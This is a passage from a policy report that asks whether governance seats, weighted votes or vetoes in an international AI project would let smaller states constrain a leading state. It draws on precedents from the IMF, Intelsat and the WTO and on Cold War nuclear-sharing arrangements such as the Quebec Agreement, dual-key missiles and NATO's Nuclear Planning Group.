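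The columnist thinks unenforced norms matter because they create habits of consultation and a common vocabulary. The norms' survival after the split is encouraging, but reaffirming a norm is easier than obeying it, and the account gives no example of a state that abandoned an attack because of one. He also warns that AI may not leave governments a decade to learn. A recipient that gives up its program this year needs its voice to have an effect on next year's models.

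Publicity offers a quicker route, because it can make ignoring advice more damaging to the leader. In the example with disputed decisions worth 95 and 5, suppose that the council publishes its objections and the leader loses 20 in reputation if it ignores one. The leader gives way on the small decision, as before, but still goes ahead with the large one because 95 is more than 20. It loses 20 in reputation, and publicity has changed neither decision. If the larger decision had been worth only 15, the leader would have given way on that too. Public advice is therefore most useful for moderately important decisions, and a recipient worried mainly about the biggest training runs should not rely on it.

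Like other forms of tied hands, the penalty could still help a recipient judge the leader's intentions. In the original example, an opportunist that expected to ignore even one published objection would lose 20 to gain 10, so it would not offer the seat.

It is unclear how large the penalty would be in practice. The experiments described earlier suggest that voters care less about broken promises to foreigners than about empty threats, and that people may forgive an ally. A government can also play down the warning. Trump has called the wider alarm about AI a "hoax", according to The Tribune, and a president who says so publicly probably expects to lose little by ignoring a council's advice.

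Legislators might make a council's objection more damaging to the leader. VOA reports that in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari shared an essay by Meta's chief AI officer about losing control of superintelligence and called on Congress to rein in the leading developers. A council's published objection to a particular model would give politicians like her something more specific to cite. The objection would hurt the leader most when many legislators were already looking for a reason to act.

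## Votes and blocking power: formal rights and real control

If a council's members have votes, they may be able to block a decision themselves instead of hoping that legislators or the public will punish the leader for it. But a state has this power only if its vote can change the result. Suppose three states hold 49, 48 and 3 percent of the votes on a council that decides by simple majority. Any two of them can outvote the third, so the state with 3 percent has as much power as the one with 49. If the shares were 51, 46 and 3 instead, the largest state would win every vote, and the other two could not block a decision even together.

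A state's power to block a decision depends on its voting share and the majority required. When a decision needs 75 percent of the votes, any state with more than 25 percent can block it alone. States with less can block it only by combining their votes.

### Three organizations with weighted votes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives larger economies more votes. Amending its charter or changing its members' quotas (the financial stakes that determine most of their votes) requires 85 percent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 percent, enough to block these decisions alone. No other country can do so, although Japan, China and Germany could together. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to shift some votes toward China and other emerging economies, but the reform took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it.

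This veto protects the United States from unwelcome changes to the IMF, but it does not give it enough votes to approve a loan.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded, shows how a state can have a veto that isn't written into the rules. In March 2015, when China was trying to persuade European governments to join, The Wall Street Journal reported that China had offered to forgo veto power. When the bank opened the next year, China held about 26 percent of the votes. The charter requires 75 percent for the most important decisions, such as electing the president or amending the charter, so China could block any of them. Chinese officials suggested that new members might dilute China's share, but it is still over 25 percent, even though the bank now has more than 100 members.

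The United States initially dominated Intelsat, the organization that built the first global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the research organization Forethought, explains that the interim agreements of 1964 based votes on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent at the start. A cap on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5 percent. The United States could therefore block any decision and pass ordinary ones alone.

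Fourteen kinds of important decisions also needed support from members other than the United States holding 12.5 percent of the votes. The Europeans could block these decisions if they all objected, because the only other members, Canada, Australia and Japan, had 8.5 percent between them. But for some of the fourteen, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days, which those three could meet exactly. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for 60 days but could not prevent it as long as all three sided with the United States. The United States had insisted on including the three in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

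The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the vote at 40 percent however much the country used the satellite system, so the United States needed other members' votes even for ordinary decisions. In 1964 it had promised to renegotiate later in return for quick agreement on interim terms that favored it. Forethought explains that the United States cared most about the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to build, and that everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. It might be less willing to make the same trade over AI if it expected its lead to grow.

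### Formal and real authority

Even members with enough votes to block a decision may not know when to use them. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's directors may have the right to reject a project, but if only the managers understand it, the directors will usually approve what the managers propose.

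In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which projects are worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, she accepts the subordinate's suggestion, provided their interests are not too opposed, because she might pick something worse on her own. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

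Suppose an AI council is the boss and a developer the subordinate, and that the council knows enough to choose with probability E = 0.2 and the developer with probability e = 0.9. The council makes an informed choice 20 percent of the time. The developer decides the outcome when only it knows enough, which happens 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the time. In the remaining 8 percent, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The developer therefore usually controls the result, even though the council always has the final say.

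A council with only a veto can refuse a proposal but not choose a different one, so it is weaker than a boss who can do both. For example, a developer might propose ten deployments, of which seven would each benefit the council's members by 10 and three would each harm them by 10. Members who cannot tell them apart expect an average benefit of 4, so they approve all ten. If they have time to examine two at random, they will catch an average of only 0.6 harmful deployments out of the three.

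Now suppose six of the ten are harmful. The members expect an average loss of 2 and refuse anything they cannot check. Their ignorance now hurts the developer, which gives it a reason to hand over its test results. A recipient offered a veto should therefore care what happens when the council lacks information. A rule that a deployment goes ahead unless members object within a month favors the developer. Members are better off if the deployment must wait until they have seen the evidence.

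Having the final say can make it harder for a council to get information. Aghion and Tirole find that when a boss's and a subordinate's interests differ enough, the subordinate may tell the boss less because she could use it to overrule him. A developer might likewise be more open with advisers than with a council that could stop its next model. Giving an advisory body a veto could therefore reduce what its members learn, unless they also gain the right to inspect.

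Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that give a subordinate more control, including an overloaded boss, urgent decisions, and several bosses who must agree before intervening. All three could apply to an AI council. Its members might each have only a few specialists, a developer might claim that a rival was weeks from overtaking it, and a veto might require several governments to act together.

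Intelsat's management gave the United States a similar advantage. COMSAT, an American company that the US government had set up, ran the system for the international committee. It had contracted for the first satellite before the interim agreements existed, so other members joined after COMSAT had made one of the most important choices. The definitive agreements moved management to Intelsat itself, in a transition that lasted until 1979. That move may have mattered to the other members as much as the cap on American votes.

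### How powerful members get their way without votes

The United States has far more influence over IMF decisions than its votes alone would give it. It had about 17 percent of the votes in 2011, when PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, reported the political scientist Randall Stone's conclusion that the United States "runs the show". In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone points to a weak Executive Board and a strong management, which the United States can approach privately. He expects American influence to be most visible when an important country urgently needs a loan and the United States wants the IMF to make an exception to its usual conditions.

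Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, separates three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee places. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal procedures, for example by lobbying officials or influencing the agenda. Structural power comes from a good outside option, meaning something a state can do without the organization, especially if it would hurt the other members.

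He argues that a state with a good outside option cannot credibly promise to follow rules that would severely damage its interests, whereas weaker states can because they have more to lose by leaving. The two sides may therefore settle on an unwritten exchange in which the weaker states get more votes than their power justifies and shape ordinary decisions, while the leading state takes control temporarily when it cares a great deal.

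If an AI council worked this way, its members might win most votes on routine products but lose the vote on the largest training run. Counting their wins would then exaggerate their control, as in the previous section's example of a leader that accepted only objections requiring little sacrifice.

The leader still has to show some restraint. Stone thinks that members penalize informal interference enough, mainly through bad publicity, to stop it from becoming routine. If the penalties were too heavy, the leader might disengage, and if they were too light, the others might leave. A leader can influence an executive with broad discretion fairly easily, but interfering with a court is harder because judges have to give legal reasons for their decisions. Recipients negotiating an AI council could therefore ask for a safety panel that must publish its reasons for approving a deployment. A private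 telephone call from the leader would be less likely to change the result than if a director could approve the deployment alone.

Some seats give their holders prestige and access but little influence over the leading state. France backed Italy's entry into the G-7, a group of large industrial democracies, and the United States backed Canada's. Their membership was valuable, and rivals envied it. But Stone writes that the United States had substantial control over the agenda and could gain leverage by threatening to take a discussion to a smaller or larger group. When it later decided to negotiate mainly through the G-20, it made the change almost effortlessly, leaving Italy and Canada with seats in a group that decided less.

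Powerful states can still dominate under a consensus rule, even though it seems to protect members better by letting any of them object. Steinberg (2002) studied consensus in the GATT and the World Trade Organization (WTO) in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*. He found that governments launched rounds of trade talks through rules-based bargaining, which produced roughly balanced results, but closed them through power-based bargaining, when the binding obligations were settled. The outcome could then be lopsided even though everyone had formally agreed, an arrangement Steinberg calls "organized hypocrisy".

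The end of the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO, shows how leading states can overcome a consensus rule. The United States and the European Community wanted developing countries to accept a package of agreements that included new rules on services and intellectual property. *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform* (Raghavan, October 1990) reported proposals that would make countries accept everything or withdraw from the GATT. The two powers threatened to withdraw themselves if they could not win enough support. When they later moved to the WTO, a developing country could still refuse to join, but refusing no longer preserved the old system.

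Formal rights were more effective in the next round. Stone describes how developing countries led by Brazil, India and China resisted further liberalization without progress on agriculture, which the industrialized countries blocked. The talks reached a stalemate, and countries with good outside options turned to bilateral and regional treaties. The objectors stopped a global agreement but did not keep the larger powers from making deals elsewhere.

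Political scientists disagree about how far power explains these departures from the rules. Biersteker et al. (2021) note that informal practice can complement formal rules as well as override them. According to Stone's summary, Kleine argues that informal lawmaking in the European Union developed to accommodate governments' domestic problems, and disputes the importance of state power there. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that institutional rules can help balance power and keep cooperation stable when power shifts.

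Seats without a veto can also bring benefits. Stone describes Morrison's finding that the World Bank used to favor developing countries on its Executive Board in its lending, although reforms have reduced this advantage.

### Going around a veto

A state may also respond to a veto by acting without the council. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, models a superpower bargaining with other veto-holding states in the United Nations Security Council. He finds that the superpower's ability to act alone or with an ally helps it win agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though it usually has to compromise.

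A hypothetical example shows how much a veto is worth when a leading state can leave the council. The leading state wants to do a training run of size 100. Each unit benefits it by 1 and harms an objecting state by 1 through added danger. If the leading state had to obey the objector's veto, there would be no run. If it could instead leave the council and go ahead, it would lose 30 because some states would stop supplying it or working with it. Leaving would still gain it 100 − 30 = 70, so it would refuse to shrink the run below 70. The objector prefers any run smaller than 100 to a full run outside the council, so the two might settle on 80.

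The veto has reduced the run by 20 but has not prevented it. If the leader lost 90 by leaving, it would accept any run larger than 10, and the objector could hope for a much bigger reduction. In this example, a veto cannot reduce the run by more than the leader would lose by leaving to get around it. The same limit applied to penalties for broken promises in the section on commitments.

Voeten also finds that the superpower can end up acting alone because others are unsure whether it would. Suppose the objector thinks that leaving would reduce the leader's gain by 90 and insists on a run no larger than 40. Leaving would actually reduce it by only 30, so the leader leaves. It gains 70 and the objector faces the full danger of 100, though both would have preferred a run of 80.

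Stone cites the former Yugoslavia and Iraq as cases where the United States sidelined the Security Council when it failed to support American policy. He adds that the United States finds force cheaper and more effective when it works with an international organization, so even the strongest state is at a disadvantage when it acts alone.

In AI, how much an ally's veto constrains the United States depends partly on suppliers. Forethought points out that the United States relies on allies more for advanced AI than it did for satellites, particularly on the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. A Dutch veto would be more effective while American companies still needed Dutch machines. It could lose much of its force once the United States had its own suppliers or had stockpiled enough chips, even if the voting rules stayed the same.

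### Who could stop what in "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most detailed voting plan for a shared AI project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI" and warns that many of its details are probably wrong.

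The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop frontier training outside the project. Non-member countries that also stopped frontier training would be "in good standing" and would receive some equity, restricted access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

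Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would have 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. The plan reserves another 10 percent for countries in good standing and lets non-founders buy the remaining 23 percent. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. MacAskill acknowledges this and thinks the United States would not join otherwise.

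Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The two requirements protect different states. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percent of the votes to reach two-thirds, which the other eight founders could supply with their 15 percent. The non-founders together would have 33 percent, just short of the third they would need to block a decision that every founder supported.

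The founders' rule gives the smaller founders much more power. Two-thirds of nine is six, so any four could block a major decision. Four average allies would have only about 7.5 percent of the votes, but the United States could not deploy a model over their objections. An alliance of exactly four would be fragile, though, because the United States would need to win over only one of them, for example by offering that government a data center or threatening its trade.

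The plan also lets companies and individuals buy some of the 23 percent, but their shares would carry no votes. It does not specify whether those shares would count toward the total used to calculate two-thirds. The table covers only the voting requirement, not the founders' rule, and assumes that the reserved 10 percent carries votes.

| Who buys the 23 percent | How the project counts it | American share of the total | Could the United States reach two-thirds alone? | Votes the others would need to block |
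|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | All 100 points carry votes | 52% | No | More than 33.3 of their 48 |
| Companies | Their shares drop out, leaving 77 points | 67.5% | Yes | They could not block |
| Companies | Their shares stay in the total but cannot vote | 52% | No | More than 10.3 of their 25 |

If the companies' shares dropped out of the voting total, the United States would reach two-thirds by itself once companies held 22 of the 23 points. The founders' rule would then be the only voting rule that could stop it. Yet the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments. Under that draft, company purchases could let the United States rewrite the treaty alone. If the shares stayed in the total, the other eight founders could block a major decision with their 15 percent, even without the founders'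 rule.

The protected list also omits some important decisions, such as whether to start a training run. It covers which company builds the AI, limits on the values and loyalties that developers give it, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. A member would need the project's approval for a training run above 10^27 FLOP, but a simple majority could apparently grant this, so the United States could approve its own run. The project's safety policy for developing AI, which would require a supermajority, might impose some limits on training. Without such limits, the allies could stop the United States from deploying a model but not from training it.

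Enforcement is among the decisions that require two-thirds of the vote, which no coalition could reach without the United States' 52 percent. The United States could therefore veto any punishment for its own violations unless the treaty barred states from voting on their own cases. For this reason, MacAskill adds physical safeguards, with kill switches in the data centers and model weights divided among the founders. The section on the design of a veto examines these safeguards.

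The AGI project's first agreements would be temporary, as Intelsat's were. Members would negotiate permanent ones within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The Europeans who accepted American dominance in 1964 expected to bargain from a stronger position later, but America's partners in an AGI project might be in a weaker position by the time they renegotiated.

Indonesia's position would be closer to that of the recipient in this report's bargain. If it stayed out and gave up frontier training, it would get roughly 0.2 percent of the equity, based on its population and an equal share for each country. Board seats would go only to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment, so Indonesia would have none. It might still profit a great deal from the money and the access to AI, but it could not block anything the project did.

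A state offered a governance seat should check which members can block which decisions, because neither a seat nor a large share of the votes guarantees the power to block any. Suppose New Zealand held 1 percent of the votes as a founder and China bought 20 percent as a non-founder. New Zealand could block the deployment of a model with the help of three other founders, while China could not block it even if every other non-founder voted with it.

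## Nuclear precedents: when allies were given a say over a decisive weapon

Between 1943 and 1966, the United States proposed four ways of sharing decisions about nuclear weapons with its allies, from a right of consent to a place on a planning committee. These offers are useful precedents because no country has used a blocking vote against a leading state's AI. They also resemble the bargain over AI seats more closely than the AI bodies of 2026 do, because some of the allies could have built nuclear weapons themselves, and Britain did.

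| Arrangement | What the United States offered | Cost to the United States | What the ally gave up | How allies judged it | Use of the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Consent before using the bomb on third parties | Little at signing, potentially a lot later | Its separate wartime project and most commercial claims | Churchill thought it the best deal available | Britain consented once and never refused |
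| Dual-key missiles, from 1958 | A key without which missiles on the host's soil could not launch | Sole control of 105 missiles | Safety, since the sites became Soviet targets | Britain, Italy and Turkey accepted, France declined | None |
| Multilateral Force, 1960–65 | Shared ships and crews, with an American veto | Money and Soviet goodwill | Money, and part of the case for national weapons | West Germany was keen, Britain and France were not | None, because the fleet never existed |
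| Nuclear Planning Group, from 1966 | Information and a part in writing guidelines | Some secrecy and time | Hopes of joint ownership and, later, the legal right to acquire the bomb | West Germany took a permanent seat | Regular use in planning, none in a decision to fire |

### Britain's right of consent

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in working out how to build an atomic bomb, but the Americans soon overtook them. The historian Andrew Brown explains that Britain did not have the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset" and urged Churchill to bargain while the country still had something to offer.

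Churchill and Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else "without each other's consent". Britain put its scientists into the American project and went without large plants of its own during the war. Churchill also disclaimed any interest in commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair, in a clause that Arneson quotes in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

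The United States gave up almost nothing by granting Britain a right of consent in 1943, because the bomb did not exist yet and Roosevelt kept the agreement from Congress. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test, Britain's representative told the joint committee overseeing the project that his government consented to the bomb's use against Japan. But Britain was also at war with Japan and had little reason to object. The Americans followed the procedure when it did not obstruct them, and nobody can know whether they would have obeyed a refusal.

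A Soviet spy reported the agreement's terms to Moscow sixteen days after the signing. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned of them in May 1947, almost four years later. In Britain, a member of Parliament had revealed some details in October 1945, as he later recalled in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1951).

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most sharing of nuclear information with other countries, including Britain. Congress passed it before a congressional committee learned of Roosevelt's earlier agreement with Churchill. Members of Congress also did not know that Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments ended it. Someone had misfiled the American copy of that promise among Roosevelt's papers.

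Prime Minister Attlee complained to President Truman that the Americans cooperated on uranium, which benefited them, but much less on information, which would have benefited Britain. Truman had signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. According to Arneson, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it might mean helping Britain build a plutonium reactor.

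### How Britain lost it

The senators who learned of the British veto wanted it removed. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* describes a November 1947 meeting at which Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper that Britain had wanted the veto partly because an American atomic attack in Europe could expose it to reprisals. The State Department now aimed to end the veto and obtain most of Britain's uranium. Vandenberg said that if this failed, he would have to propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain, which badly needed the money.

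The administration did not want to make uranium an open condition of the aid. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), Lovett warned that European governments would react badly. But he expected Congress to write uranium clauses into the aid bill if the talks with Britain failed.

In January 1948 Britain agreed to replace the Quebec Agreement with an informal arrangement that contained no right of consent. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, reported to the Joint Committee that the British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship any of a uranium stockpile of about 3,200 tons. They went home halfway through the talks and returned willing to give up most of it. The United States would also receive all the uranium mined in the Belgian Congo for the next two years.

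Britain kept enough ore to run its own program and got an exchange of information in nine fields. Lovett thought the exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor". He was pleased to have eliminated the "embarrassing political provisions", and described the clause on the bomb as a duty to consult Britain, although it had required Britain's consent.

So the United States got out of this promise without breaking it, by persuading Britain to give up its veto at a time when Britain needed American aid and information more than a veto it might never use. A recipient with a veto over AI could face the same choice if its banks and hospitals came to depend on American models. The leading state could then take back the veto without incurring any penalty for overriding it, because the recipient would have agreed.

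Secrecy weakened the promise further, because voters cannot punish a president for breaking a promise they have never heard of. When the senators learned of this one, they threatened trouble if the administration kept it. A recipient would be safer with a veto that the leader's legislature had publicly approved, although the legislature might well refuse to approve one.

Making a commitment public does not ensure that a state will keep it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was public, but the US Senate never approved it as a treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2018. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, reports that international inspectors found Iran continued to comply for a while after the withdrawal.

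Britain's uranium did not protect its veto either. The ore gave Britain bargaining power, but it also gave the Americans a reason to reopen the agreement, and they secured the ore and ended the veto in the same negotiation. Lovett expected new techniques to eventually reduce American dependence on imported ore. American companies may likewise one day manage without Dutch machines.

Meanwhile, Britain kept its side of the bargain by continuing to withhold atomic information from other countries, even what it had discovered itself. According to *Independence Reconsidered*, a chapter on British atomic policy, Britain feared that sharing it would end any chance of renewed cooperation with the United States.

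### From consent to being informed

Attlee tried to recover part of the right in December 1950. He flew to Washington after Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering using the bomb against China, which had just entered the Korean War. According to Jessup (1950), *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, Truman promised not to consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down did not make it any better.

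Truman's advisers had recommended that he make no commitment restricting American action. The next day they drafted a public statement saying only that he wished to keep the prime minister informed of developments. American officials then asked the British to delete the earlier promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files.

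In just over seven years, Britain went from a right of consent to an unwritten promise of consultation, and then to a published statement that the United States wished to keep it informed. Each change gave Britain less say, although the two countries remained close allies throughout.

Britain regained American cooperation by building its own weapons. It decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, and in 1958 Congress relaxed the law to allow extensive sharing again. Britain could build the bomb because many of its scientists had worked on the American project and brought home what they had learned. A country that had stopped frontier AI development for ten years might find it much harder to start again.

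### A second key

From 1958, the United States gave some allies a physical role in launching its missiles. It stationed 60 Thor missiles in England, then 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey. At the Thor sites, a British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either could prevent an attack by refusing to turn his key. Italy and Turkey had similar arrangements. American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads, so no host could fire one alone.

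This right was stronger than the one in the Quebec Agreement because the missile would not launch without a British officer. Britain therefore did not have to learn of an American decision, object in time and hope that the president would listen.

But the key applied only to missiles on the host's territory. The three countries together had 105, while the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads by the early 1960s. If Britain had refused to launch its Thors, an American president could have sent bombers or used missiles based elsewhere. On the earlier measure of constraint, an objection had a close to 100 percent chance of stopping the launch, but the leader would have lost very little by not launching.

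The hosts accepted the missiles largely for other reasons. Italy wanted more standing in NATO, the American-led military alliance, and Turkey saw the missiles as proof that the United States would defend it. In return they accepted a greater risk of Soviet attack, because the missiles stood above ground and were easy to hit. Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, turned down missiles on these terms because he wanted control of the warheads. He is a good example of a recipient who discounted a seat, though he wanted the power to fire the missiles as well as to block their use.

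No host ever had to decide whether to turn its key. Turkey's key let it block a launch but gave it no say over whether the missiles stayed. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove the Jupiters from Turkey. He did not ask the Turkish government, which had objected when the Americans raised the idea the year before, and the missiles were gone by the following April.

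The physical controls that followed protected the American veto. Members of Congress who visited European bases in 1960 worried that allied soldiers could seize or fire American weapons without permission. From 1962 the United States fitted weapons in Europe with electronic locks that needed an American code. A recipient that relies on a technical lock on AI chips (examined in the next section) should therefore ask who holds the code.

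Britain later turned down another chance to hold a second key. In the early 1980s, when the United States was about to station cruise missiles in Britain, Margaret Thatcher's government could have had dual control by buying the missiles. It chose to rely instead on a 1952 understanding that the two governments would decide jointly, in light of the circumstances at the time, whether to use American bases in Britain. An ally that trusted Washington less might have bought the missiles to get dual control.

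### The fleet that never sailed

West Germany posed a harder problem. Hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops were stationed just across its border. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but American officials feared that it would one day want them anyway, as Britain and France had. So they wanted to give it a larger part in NATO's nuclear forces without giving it a bomb.

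Under the best-known version of the Multilateral Force proposal, NATO members would jointly own 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with sailors from several countries on every ship. No country could withdraw a ship for national use, and the United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles. Sailors from several NATO countries tested mixed crewing on an American destroyer in 1964 and 1965.

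With the American veto, the West Germans would pay a large share of the cost of missiles that they could use only if the United States agreed, and the United States already had plenty of missiles. Without the veto, Congress would almost certainly have refused, and the Soviet Union would have seen West Germany as able to launch nuclear weapons. Some American officials hinted that they might reconsider the veto if Europe united politically, but that prospect was too distant to settle the matter. The United States, like the leader in the earlier example, could offer only a seat that was too weak or a veto that was too strong.

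The West German government supported the plan anyway, because joint ownership would have raised its status and brought it closer to nuclear decisions. West German politicians were divided, and some preferred to work with France. De Gaulle opposed the fleet. Britain disliked the expense and in 1964 proposed a different force built around existing British and American weapons. That December, President Johnson decided to stop pressing the allies, and the project faded over the next two years.

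The most important recipient wanted the seat, so the plan did not fail simply because the allies thought the seat was worthless. It failed mainly because other allies did not want it, Congress was doubtful, and the Soviet Union would not agree to a nuclear nonproliferation treaty while the fleet remained possible. By 1966 the United States cared more about the treaty than about the fleet.

Offers of seats in AI governance could run into the same trouble. The United States might find a form of shared control that Japan liked and Congress would tolerate, but China might then refuse to join a wider agreement on AI unless the United States gave up that arrangement.

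### The consultative seat that West Germany accepted

Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, suggested in 1965 that a small group of allies discuss nuclear planning. NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, without France. It began with seven members, of which the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany were permanent.

NATO's Nuclear Planning Group had no ships, keys or votes that could stop a launch. But its members learned more about American weapons and war plans, and they helped write guidelines for using the weapons. British and West German officials drafted much of the guidance on the first use of short-range nuclear weapons, which NATO adopted in 1969. This mattered a great deal to West Germany, because many of those weapons would have exploded on German soil.

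The United States gave up some secrecy and some of its officials' time. It had already said in 1962 that it would consult allies before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances permitted. The new group did not change that condition, and no president has ever had to decide whether to skip consultation because of it.

West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975. In doing so, it gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons from anyone and any remaining hope of joint ownership along the lines of the Multilateral Force. Many conservatives hated the treaty. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, had compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

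West Germany is the best counterexample to the argument against offering seats that barely constrain the leader. It was a capable state that had wanted a share in nuclear weapons, but it accepted consultation instead and later renounced the weapons for good. If the fourth premise were right that recipients give up little or nothing for such seats, West Germany should have held out for more.

The strongest of several other explanations for what West Germany did is the American security guarantee. The United States had more than 200,000 troops in the country, and a Soviet invasion would have killed many of them at once, which made it much harder for a president to stay out of the war. Keeping them there was also very expensive. On this view, West Germany gave up the bomb in return for protection, and the committee was a courtesy. When it signed the treaty, West Germany declared that it assumed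 NATO would continue to ensure its security.

The American security guarantee and troops were in place long before 1966, and West Germany had still wanted a nuclear role, so they cannot by themselves explain why it stopped asking for joint ownership of nuclear weapons. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, created that year, was one of the things that had changed. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also suggests that West Germany's seat in the group had some value. Before the treaty was finished, the United States assured its allies that the treaty would not prohibit NATO's nuclear consultations. It would have had less reason to do so if West Germany had thought the seat was only symbolic.

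The pressure on West Germany had also changed. The United States had dropped the Multilateral Force, so the seat was the only new arrangement West Germany could get. In August 1966 Senator Mike Mansfield introduced a resolution calling for large cuts in American forces in Europe. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard visited Washington that September to ask for relief from payments that offset the cost of the American troops, and Johnson refused. Erhard's government collapsed within a few months. A government that fears losing its protector's army may accept a weak seat even if it doubts the seat's value, like the survey participants who made concessions to a stronger China while doubting its assurances.

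West German politics also influenced the decision to sign the treaty. Willy Brandt became chancellor in October 1969, wanting better relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and his government signed about five weeks later. The previous government had the same seat in the planning group but had not signed.

Sweden had worked on nuclear weapons but joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group or a formal American guarantee, so a state could renounce the bomb without a seat. France could have had a seat but chose its own weapons, so the offer of a seat was not enough to persuade it to give them up.

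The seat most plausibly helped to complete a much larger package. The American army's protection of West Germany made up for most of what the seat lacked, as a small payment did for the advisory seat in the worked example. The case refutes the claim that recipients will not accept seats that barely constrain the leader. But it gives little reason to think that India, which has no American troops to protect it, would give up frontier AI for a place on a similar committee.

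West Germany had also given up less than it might seem, because its 1954 promise already ruled out making the bomb at home, and trying to get one another way would have risked its alliance and perhaps a war. A middle power with little prospect of building frontier AI would be in a similar position.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, in August 1945, and Britain had already consented both times. Everyone can agree on what counts as using one, and someone has to give the order.

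AI has no single moment of use equivalent to the atomic attack on Japan. A company trains a model in stages, tests it, uses it internally, releases it to some customers and then keeps changing it. A government with a right of consent over "use" could reasonably claim that the right covered any of these steps, and the leading state could just as reasonably disagree. Two weeks of consultation would have delayed the attack on Japan only once, but a developer that released 20 new versions a year and had to consult for two weeks on each, one at a time, would spend 40 weeks of the year waiting.

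Restraint also means giving up more with AI than with nuclear weapons. The United States ordinarily loses nothing by not firing a missile, which can still deter an attack. An AI company that leaves a finished model unused loses revenue and perhaps its lead. A leading state that readily gave an ally a say over nuclear war might therefore be much less willing to let that ally delay a commercial product.

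Governments owned the bombs and employed the people who would use them. When Roosevelt promised not to use the bomb without British consent, he was making a promise about his own armed forces. An American president who promised the Netherlands a veto over AI training runs would have to control private companies, which would probably require Congress to pass a law and courts to uphold it. The companies would also want to protect their trade secrets from foreign inspectors. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a plan for verifying the ban on biological weapons partly because of such concerns.

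AI work could also be easier to hide than missiles were. Turkey knew where its Jupiters were and could see whether anyone was preparing to launch them. The Biological Weapons Convention is a more worrying precedent for AI, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union ran a large secret program until defectors exposed it. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification for this reason. Large data centers are easier to find than biological laboratories, but an inspector outside one cannot tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model.

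The NATO allies also wanted something different from most recipients of AI seats. West Germans feared that the United States would use nuclear weapons on German soil, but also that it would withhold them and let the Soviet army through. A veto would have helped only with the first fear, while consultation could help a little with both because it let them argue for restraint in some situations and firmness in others. A country that mainly wants to stop a dangerous training run has less use for a seat that only lets it argue.

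The nuclear cases are most relevant to the largest training runs. These runs are few, require enormous data centers, and begin with a deliberate decision, so a government could hold something like a second key. The comparison is much weaker for deployment, especially inside a company, where an engineer can put a new model to work without anyone outside knowing.

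## A veto over training or deployment: what it would consist of

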